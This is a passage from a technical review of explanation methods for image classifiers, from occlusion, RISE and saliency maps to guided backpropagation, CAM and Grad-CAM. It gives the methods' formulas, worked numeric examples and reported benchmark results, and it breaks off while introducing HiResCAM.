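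In layer 5, Zeiler and Fergus found average scores of 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. The layer 7 averages differed little, at 0.069, 0.068 and 0.069 for the three parts and 0.073 for random parts. They conclude that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between parts, and suggest that the higher layers may do more to distinguish breeds.

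The difference in layer 5 is clear for the eyes and weaker for the nose, where the nose and random scores each have a reported uncertainty of ±0.017. But position could explain the difference more simply, because fifth-layer units are tied to positions in the image. If the five heads were in similar places, covering every left eye would have affected much the same units each time, whatever the square was hiding, while covering random parts would not. A fairer control would cover the same place in photographs that have different things there.

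### Patch size and redundant evidence

A small square may hide too little of the image to change the classifier's output, while a large one hides several things together and blurs the map. The right size depends on the object, so the researcher may not know what size to use in advance.

Redundant evidence is a more serious problem. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs and the "dog" score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. A square that covers one dog at a time never changes the score, so the occlusion map is blank, although the dogs are the only evidence the network uses.

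Fong and Vedaldi deal with this by searching for a mask that can hide several regions together. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) for each pixel, and the program looks for

$$m^*=\arg\min_m\;\lambda\sum_u\big(1-m(u)\big)+f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big),$$

where $f_c$ is the output for class $c$, $\Phi(x;m)$ is the photograph after deletion, and $\lambda$ sets the price of deleting pixels. Gradient descent takes 300 steps to find a mask, fewer than the 484 passes in the example above.

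The search also finds masks that change the classifier's output by adding patterns to the image rather than removing the object. In one photograph, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognized. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi restrict the mask to coarse, smooth shapes, shift it randomly during the search, and blur pixels instead of replacing them with a constant colour.

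The learned masks did better than ordinary occlusion on one test and worse on another. Boxes fitted to the masks had error rates of 43 to 44% on ImageNet, compared with 49 to 51% for boxes fitted to occlusion maps. But on COCO, the most important point in an occlusion map lay on the right object in 44.5% of tests, compared with 37.5% for the learned masks. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their masks to do well at these tasks, since a mask may cover only the smallest part that matters, or a misleading clue such as the spoon.

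Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks instead of a search, so they need only the network's inputs and outputs. Their program switches each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and darkens the photograph wherever the mask is low. The importance of pixel $u$ is

$$S(u)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(u),$$

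where $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. If one ignores the smoothing, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) does in its account of the method, $S(u)$ is simply the average output over the masks that leave pixel $u$ visible.

This solves the example with two dogs. Suppose each dog fits in one cell. If either dog is visible, the score is 1. If a patch of background is visible, the score is 1 unless both dogs are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average score is 0.75. Both dogs therefore stand out from the background.

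Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks on one network and 8,000 on ResNet-50. They compared it with moving a 64-pixel square across the image in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 441 passes through the network. One of their measures, a form of the pixel-flipping score, removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability. On ResNet-50, the average probability was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for the moving square, where lower is better, but RISE used about 18 times as many passes.

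RISE remains in use. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, presents it as a method for any vision model. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves print several RISE maps with noisy backgrounds, which they attribute partly to using a limited number of masks. The survey therefore overstates the maps' quality when it describes them as smooth and free of noise.

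### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

A convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it, so every occlusion method has to fill the covered area with something. A grey square is a natural choice because it is close to the average colour, but it has four straight edges, and first-layer filters respond to edges. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly note that a network may classify an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start from a blurred image when adding pixels and use a constant colour when removing them. During removal, the constant colour lowers the probability faster than blurring does, but the colour itself, rather than the missing evidence, may cause some of that drop.

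One check is to repeat the test with different replacements. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks using blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 photographs, replacing the masked regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly in all three cases, so it is unlikely that the masks worked only because of the blur.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the replacement pixels can distort predictions. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each photograph hidden at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which make some sense for an image full of black squares. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a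 quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels had little to do with the old ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that removing pixels at random can add information, and so may disturb a prediction more than removing them in an orderly way.

The colour of the patches also matters. LIME hides image regions in many combinations and fits a simple model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight replacement colours, and the regions it ranked as most important for ResNet-50 agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

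A single 50-pixel square covers only 5% of a 224-pixel image, so Zeiler and Fergus's maps are probably less affected by this bias. RISE darkens about half of the image each time, although its masks have soft edges. Hiding many regions together helps when the evidence is redundant, but it makes the images less like the training data.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. Training the network on images with missing patches reduces the bias, but the network being explained is then different from the original. The other remedy applies to vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of separate patches. Researchers can leave patches out of the set entirely, which keeps the predictions much more stable.

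Blacking out patches can still make a transformer misclassify an image. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumor". When they black out irrelevant patches, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They correct the network's class scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz+b$, without changing the network itself. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the uncorrected prediction for the whole image.

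This takes little computation, and Sridhar and colleagues report that it often does as well as retraining or redesigning the network. But the formula is designed to restore the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour itself, so it may remove some of the effect that occlusion is supposed to measure.

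## Tracing a score back to pixels: saliency maps and guided backpropagation

An occlusion map requires hundreds of forward passes. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues instead used the gradient of a class score, which takes a single backward pass, and called the result a saliency map. The calculation is almost the same as the deconvnet's. A year later another group combined the two methods into guided backpropagation, which usually gives sharper pictures than either.

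### From a linear score to a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier whose score for class $c$ is just a weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(I)=w_c^{\top}I+b_c$, with the image $I$ written as one long list of numbers. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight determines how much a given change in that pixel moves the score. A convolutional network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular photograph $I_0$ a first-order Taylor approximation treats it as one:

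$$S_c(I)\approx S_c(I_0)+w^{\top}(I-I_0),\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The weights $w$ now depend on the photograph, so two photographs of the same class have different maps.

Backpropagation gives three derivatives for each pixel, one per colour. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest of their absolute values,

$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|,$$

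where $k$ runs over the colours. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel's saliency is 0.7. Simonyan and colleagues compute such a map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and average the ten.

Taking absolute values hides whether more green would raise the score or lower it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) justify it in *SmoothGrad* by noting that the derivatives are positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. They got clearer pictures with absolute values on ImageNet photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their dataset, the sign is informative and worth keeping.

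Simonyan and colleagues also describe high-saliency pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will, so the expectation needs testing.

### Using the maps to find objects

Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps in ImageNet's 2013 localization contest, in which an entry could name up to five classes for a photograph and had to draw a box for each. A box around the brightest part of a map would often be too small, because the map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. They therefore used the map only to collect colour samples, taking the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background's. A standard program called GraphCut then used these colours to assign every pixel to the object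 or the background. They drew a box around the largest connected object region and repeated the procedure for each of the five most probable classes.

The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from image labels, but they point out that it still beat their own 2012 entry, a detector trained on locations, which had an error of 50.0%.

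This comparison overstates how well the saliency maps did, because an answer needed both the right label and the right box, and the group's classifiers had improved since 2012. The Oxford team's classification error was about 27% in 2012, while the 2013 network had 17.7% on the validation set. If the two localization entries classified at roughly those rates, the boxes were wrong for about 31% of the correctly labelled photographs in 2012 and about 35% in 2013. By this estimate, the saliency maps did nearly as well as a detector trained on locations, which is still a good result for a method trained without boxes. GraphCut accounts for some of that result, but the contest didn't measure how much.

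### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues then compared their backward pass with the deconvnet's, one kind of layer at a time. Both methods send a signal back through a convolution by using the flipped filter. In a max-pooling region only the largest value affects the output, so backpropagation sends the derivative to that value's position and zero to the others, as the deconvnet does with its pooling switches.

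The two methods differ only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. The deconvnet blocks the signal wherever it is negative, whatever the forward input was. Guided backpropagation applies both rules. In the table, $x$ is the ReLU's forward input, $r$ is the signal returning from above, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last column applies each rule to four units with forward inputs (2, −1, 3, −4) and returning signal (−1, 2, 5, −3).

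| Method | Signal passed down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | $r\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>0]$ | (−1, 0, 5, 0) |
| Deconvnet | $r\cdot\mathbf{1}[r>0]$ | (0, 2, 5, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | $r\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r>0]$ | (0, 0, 5, 0) |

The first unit was active and lowered the score. The gradient includes this influence, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation remove it. The second unit was inactive, so it contributed nothing to the score, but the deconvnet still passes its signal back because increasing the unit's output would have raised the score. All three methods keep the signal from the third unit, which was active and raised the score, and block the signal from the fourth.

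Only the first row of the table gives a derivative. A bright pixel in a saliency map is one to which the score is sensitive, but brightness in a deconvnet or guided backpropagation image has no such definition. Simonyan and colleagues conclude that gradient-based visualization generalizes the deconvnet, since it also works for fully connected layers. This understates the difference between the two methods. AlexNet has a ReLU after every layer except the last, so they apply different rules at seven points between a class score and the pixels.

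### A network without pooling switches

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper mainly about which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, their best network with ordinary pooling had an error of 9.74%, and the version without pooling had 9.08%. Adding the extra convolutions but keeping the pooling gave 9.31%, so most of the gain came from the larger network, and pooling was unnecessary. A bigger all-convolutional network trained on ImageNet had a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth of the parameters.

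Springenberg and colleagues then wanted to see what this network had learned. The deconvnet seemed to have an advantage here, because a network without pooling has no switches, so the pictures depend only on the weights and not on any photograph. This worked for the first three layers and showed that the familiar striped filters appeared only in the third. In higher layers, the pictures had no sharp or recognizable structure. They explain that a lower-layer unit responds to roughly one pattern, which the deconvnet can redraw, while a higher-layer unit responds to many different images that no single picture can represent. Getting a picture for such a unit requires starting from a particular photograph.

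Guided backpropagation makes the visualization depend on the photograph again. It uses the pattern of ReLUs that the photograph activates in place of the missing switches.

To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides of two in the trained network with max pooling, which gave the deconvnet switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have disadvantaged the deconvnet, so they also tried CaffeNet, which has pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

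"Striving for Simplicity" describes the new reconstructions as "significantly more accurate", but it compares them only by how they look, and its CaffeNet check shows only four photographs. Guided backpropagation takes information from the photograph at every ReLU, so the extra detail could come from the photograph rather than from what the unit detects. Later work found that much of the detail does come from the photograph.

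### A high gradient on a pixel that carries no signal

A true derivative can also mislead, because it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel rather than how much evidence each pixel provides for the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that derivatives indicate which changes would make an image more or less like a car, while a user usually wants to know what makes it a car.

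When a score saturates, its derivative with respect to a feature can be zero even though removing the feature would change the score. Suppose the score is $S=\min(x,1)$, and the feature $x$ equals 2 in some photograph. Removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the derivative is zero because the score stays at 1 when $x$ changes slightly.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show that the opposite can happen even in a purely linear model. Their image has two pixels, and the model has to recover a quantity $s$ despite some unrelated noise $e$:

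$$x=s\,(1,0)+e\,(1,1)=(s+e,\;e).$$

The weights (1, −1) do this perfectly, since $(s+e)-e=s$. For example, with $s=0.5$ and $e=0.3$, the pixels are 0.8 and 0.3 and the output is 0.5. The gradient is (1, −1), so a saliency map makes both pixels equally bright. But the second pixel contains only noise, and the model subtracts it to cancel the noise in the first. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the same result, because without ReLUs all three methods reduce to the weights.

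Changing the noise can also change the map, even if the signal stays the same. If the noise entered the pixels in the proportion (1, 2), the best weights would be (1, −½), and the second pixel's saliency would halve.

The saliency map correctly shows that the output depends on the second pixel, and covering that pixel would change the output. But a bright pixel isn't necessarily part of the object. Something similar could happen in a photograph if a network subtracts the brightness of the background from that of the object, which would make the background bright in the map.

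Kindermans and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the two-pixel model, using VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they assumed a direction for the signal in its input, subtracted the estimated signal, and measured how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output. If the direction is right, the remainder should predict very little. The direction of the neuron's own weights removed some of the information about the output in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in higher layers.

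Directions that they estimated from data did much better. For a linear neuron with output $y$, the estimate is

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

which gives the correct answer, (1, 0), in the two-pixel example if the signal and the noise are uncorrelated. Kindermans and colleagues derived these directions from the same criterion that they used for the test, so it isn't surprising that they won, even on new photographs. But that doesn't explain the poor result for the weights, which is bad news for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. Both methods build their pictures by adding up copies of filters, and this makes sense as a picture of the input only if a filter resembles the pattern it detects.

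### Noisy maps and two remedies

Saliency maps are also hard to read, because bright pixels are often scattered over the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that this scatter comes from fluctuations in the derivatives, though the pixels may really matter to the network. They gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives varied sharply, even though the network always classified the image correctly.

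Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\eta_i),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $M_c$ is the gradient map and $\eta_i$ is random noise. They recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of the pixel values, and found little change beyond about 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, the averaged maps looked more coherent than the plain gradients.

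Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye and say there is no ground truth to measure against. If some of the scattered pixels do matter, smoothing hides them. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid samples add more noise to the map. A few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest of the displayed map can look almost black unless one caps the values, for example at the 99th percentile.

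Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the scattered pixels carry information. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch was useless for classification, but saliency maps still had clearly nonzero values there. The researchers take this as evidence that the maps can be untruthful. A more cautious reading is that the network is sensitive to changes in the patch because the patch never varied in training, so the network was not trained to ignore them. The gradient would then accurately measure a sensitivity that never matters in practice.

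Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, deals with saturation. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, changes it gradually into the photograph $x$, and adds up the derivatives along the way. The value for pixel $i$ is

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example with $S=\min(x,1)$ and $x=2$, the derivative along the path from a baseline of 0 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average derivative, ½, by the change in $x$, 2, gives 1, which is the whole score. In general, the values add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

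Integrated gradients requires choosing a baseline, and any pixel that matches the baseline gets a value of zero, whatever it shows. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white background would never be highlighted. Neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients solves the two-pixel problem. SmoothGrad leaves the gradient at (1, −1), because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0.8, −0.3), so the noise pixel still gets a nonzero value.

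### Testing the maps by flipping pixels

Samek and colleagues tried to replace visual judgement with a measurement, now usually called pixel flipping. They divide an image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, rank them by their values in the heatmap, and replace them with random colours one after another, starting with the highest. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly. Their summary figure is the average fall,

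$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\right\rangle,$$

where $f$ is the score of the predicted class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. They made up to 100 replacements, which changed 15.7% of each image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, ImageNet and two collections of scenes called MIT Places and SUN397.

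Samek and colleagues compared gradients and the deconvnet with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that several of them had helped to invent. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs according to how much each one contributed. LRP ranked first on all three datasets, the deconvnet second and gradients last. On SUN397, gradients did worse than a random ranking. They explain that the network was trained on MIT Places, so its derivatives may be unreliable on images from elsewhere.

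They also compared file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap marks only what matters and should therefore compress well. For ImageNet photographs, the average heatmap PNG was 177 KB for gradients, 164 KB for the deconvnet and 154 KB for LRP. File size is weak evidence of quality, since a blank heatmap would produce the smallest file.

The gradient ranks last partly because it predicts the effect of a small change, while the test makes a large one by replacing 81 pixels with random colours. Samek and colleagues accept that gradients address a slightly different problem. The altered images are also unlike anything the network saw in training, as are the images with grey squares used to make occlusion maps.

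Kindermans and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG-16, filling each region with its average colour. Their simple estimate of the signal direction did worse than the neuron's weights, even though only the estimate solves the two-pixel example, so getting the linear case right is not enough to do well at pixel flipping. A refined version that treats active and inactive neurons separately did best by a wide margin.

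Two later comparisons avoid testing a network on altered images when it was trained only on unaltered ones. Kim and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the CIFAR-10 images, trained new networks on what was left, and measured their accuracy. Low accuracy means the removed pixels were useful. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used unaltered computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes. Their network answered questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and they measured how much of the heatmap's total value lay on the object the question was about.

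| Method | Share of heatmap on the object (higher is better) | Score after removal and retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | not reported | 0.5562 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.5568 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.5504 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.5536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.5428 |
| LRP | 0.85 | not reported |

In the retraining test, removing the pixels with the highest gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. The other methods did only slightly better, and Kim and colleagues report no margins of error, so their ranking may not mean much. The differences on the generated scenes are larger, but Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark. With the settings that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower, about the same as the plain gradient. The score for integrated gradients fell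 to 0.27 with a black baseline.

The deconvnet, which came second in pixel flipping, was one of the two worst methods on the generated scenes. The different networks and tasks may explain this, but the choice of classes and images may too. Samek and colleagues made heatmaps only for the network's predicted class, and many ImageNet photographs have one main object. A method that marks the main object regardless of the class would do well on such photographs but badly in a scene with ten objects where only the tiny cyan sphere matters.

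Smilkov and colleagues tested how well guided backpropagation and other methods distinguish between classes. They took photographs with two recognizable objects, such as a cat and a dog, made one map for each class, and subtracted one map from the other. If a method separates the classes, the difference should be positive on one object and negative on the other. Guided backpropagation separated the classes least, and the researchers could not explain why.

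## Locating the evidence for a class: class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures, but its picture for "cat" is often nearly the same as its picture for "dog". Class activation mapping (CAM) produces a blurry heatmap that clearly depends on the chosen class. It stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing down to the pixels, and it works only for networks that end in a particular way. Grad-CAM, introduced in 2016, uses gradients to extend CAM to other convolutional networks, but its approximation sometimes highlights regions the network does not use.

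### Splitting a class score by position

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use networks with a simple ending. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with the average of its values, and one linear layer turns these averages into class scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Without the bias, the class score is

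$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}.$$

The second step only changes the order of addition. The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, and its average equals the class score.

For example, take two maps of 2 × 2 positions, with weights 2 and −1:

$$2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

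The average of the result is 5/4 = 1.25. Pooling first gives the same score, since the two maps have averages of 1 and 0.75, and 2 × 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. The bottom left position raises the score most, and the top right position lowers it.

Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

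The map explains a class's score, which is not quite the same as explaining why the network ranks that class above the others. Adding 1 to the second map's weight for every class would raise all the scores by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged. But the class activation map in the example would become (2, 0) in the top row and (6, 0) in the bottom row, and the evidence against the class would disappear.

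Each position in the map corresponds to a position in the last convolutional layer, where a unit's receptive field covers a large part of the image. To display the map, a program enlarges it to the size of the image and lays it on top, which makes the evidence seem to lie directly beneath each bright position.

### The accuracy lost and the boxes gained

AlexNet and VGG-16 end in several fully connected layers, which Zhou and colleagues had to replace with a convolutional layer with 1,024 maps, average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. They also shortened GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google.

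To draw a box, they kept the positions where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and enclosed the largest connected region. They compared these boxes with those from Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method. The table gives top-5 errors on the validation set in percent. Localization again requires both the right label and the right box.

| Network | Classification, original | Classification, rebuilt | Localization, gradient | Localization, CAM |
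|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11.3 | 13.2 | 50.55 | 43.00 |
| VGG-16 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 51.46 | 45.14 |
| AlexNet | 19.5 | 26.3 | 52.64 | 52.16 |
| AlexNet, two more convolutional layers | – | 20.9 | – | 49.53 |

Removing the fully connected layers reduced AlexNet's accuracy the most, and the extra classification errors probably cancelled most of the gain from better bounding boxes. Adding two convolutional layers restored most of its accuracy.

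GoogLeNet already ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so CAM works on it without changes. But its last maps have only 7 × 7 positions, and the localization error was 49.34%, little better than the gradient method's. Removing several layers gave 14 × 14 maps and reduced the error to 43.00%, but also lowered classification accuracy.

Oquab and colleagues had used the highest value in each map rather than the average. Zhou and colleagues argue that the maximum depends on only one distinctive part of the object, while the average rises with every part the network finds. Their results support this: GoogLeNet classified about as well with max pooling as with average pooling, but its localization error was higher, at 45.26%.

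The best-known result is an error of 37.1% on the test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on object locations. A GoogLeNet trained on locations had an error of 26.7%. The 37.1% result used an extra rule for choosing boxes, without which the error was 42.9%. The rule selects two boxes for each of the two most probable classes and one for the third, instead of one box for each of five classes. Zhou and colleagues adopted it because it improved their validation results, which they could measure only with hand-drawn boxes.

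In an experiment with photographs of 200 bird species, CAM's boxes were useful even when they were inexact. Only 41.0% of them overlapped well enough with the hand-drawn box to count as correct, compared with 5.5% by chance. But cropping the photographs to CAM's boxes raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% for hand-drawn boxes.

### Taking the weights from gradients

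In a network with several fully connected layers, no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the average gradient instead:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha^c_k$ estimates how much the class score rises when map $k$ becomes slightly more active, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and applies a ReLU.

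In the example above, increasing one value in the first map by a small amount raises that map's average by a quarter as much, and the weight of 2 then doubles the effect. The derivative is therefore 0.5 at every position of the first map and −0.25 at every position of the second. These are also the averages, so Grad-CAM gives

$$\max\left(0,\;0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\1.25&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

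This is the positive part of the CAM map divided by four, the number of positions. The factor disappears when the program rescales the map for display. (Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, include a ReLU in their formula for CAM as well, but the original definition has none.)

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes in the photograph. Without it, their top-1 localization error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows the evidence against a class. In the example, this leaves only the top right position, with a value of 0.5.

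Grad-CAM needs no rebuilding or retraining, so VGG-16 keeps its accuracy. In the main comparison, Grad-CAM's top-1 localization error was 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16. The original network's top-1 classification error was 30.38%, and the rebuilt network's was 33.40%. The box was therefore right for about 62% of the correctly labeled photographs with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM did slightly better overall because it could use the better classifier.

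Grad-CAM also works for outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. When the question was "What color is the firehydrant?", the map highlighted the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red", its yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

### Choosing a layer and adding detail

Grad-CAM can start from any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one. Its units respond to more complex patterns than those in earlier layers, and its maps retain spatial positions, which the fully connected layers discard. When they tried progressively earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the highlighted regions matched the object less closely.

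However, the last layer's maps are coarse. In VGG-16, an image 224 pixels wide gives a grid of 14 × 14 positions, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this coarseness is one reason Grad-CAM missed the thin frames of some bicycles. Such a map can show that the cat matters for "tiger cat", but not whether its stripes do.

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to supply the missing detail. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture for the same class. The product is bright only where both are bright. For "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog beside it.

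Guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for every class, so nearly all the dependence on class comes from the coarse map. Most of the sharp lines inside the region highlighted for "tiger cat" would also appear in the guided backpropagation picture for "dog", so they are not specific evidence for "tiger cat", though they may look like it.

### Two studies with people

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a visualization was for. They chose photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset that contained exactly two kinds of object and used four methods to visualize each kind. The 90 combinations of photograph and class gave 360 visualizations. The participants, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were asked which of the two kinds of object a visualization depicted. Each visualization received nine answers.

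People answered correctly 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing between two options, and 53.33% of the time with the deconvnet. Guided Grad-CAM and the combination of the deconvnet with Grad-CAM both reached 61.23%. Grad-CAM clearly helped, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

In the other study, which was about trust, 54 workers compared a picture from AlexNet with one from VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with an average precision of 79.09 compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with 2 meaning that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

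Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people trust the better model. Participants did prefer the better network, but most of that preference also appeared with guided backpropagation, whose pictures hardly depend on the class. They may have preferred VGG-16's pictures because they looked cleaner. The study compared only two networks, so it can't show whether people would recognize the better of another pair.

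Neither study measured whether the pictures show what the network uses. To measure this, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all regions identically, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than guided backpropagation did, but only weakly.

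A more practical test used a network trained on photographs from an image search engine to distinguish doctors from nurses. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was only 82%. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. Selvaraju and colleagues then found that 78% of the doctors in the training photographs were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set without making it larger, accuracy rose to 90%. The counts and the retraining confirmed the problem that the maps had suggested, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how accurate the maps were.

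### Highlighting areas that the network ignores

Averaging the gradients is harmless in a network built for CAM, because the derivative is the same at every position of a map. In other networks it can vary. Suppose the score depends on a single 2 × 2 map, with (1, 0) in the top row and (3, 0) in the bottom row, and each position has its own weight. The top left weight is 4 and the others are zero, so the score is 4 × 1 = 4. The gradients equal these weights and average 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the map unchanged. Its brightest position is at the bottom left, which has no effect on the score.

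Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identify this problem and propose to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value in a map by its own derivative and then adds up the maps:

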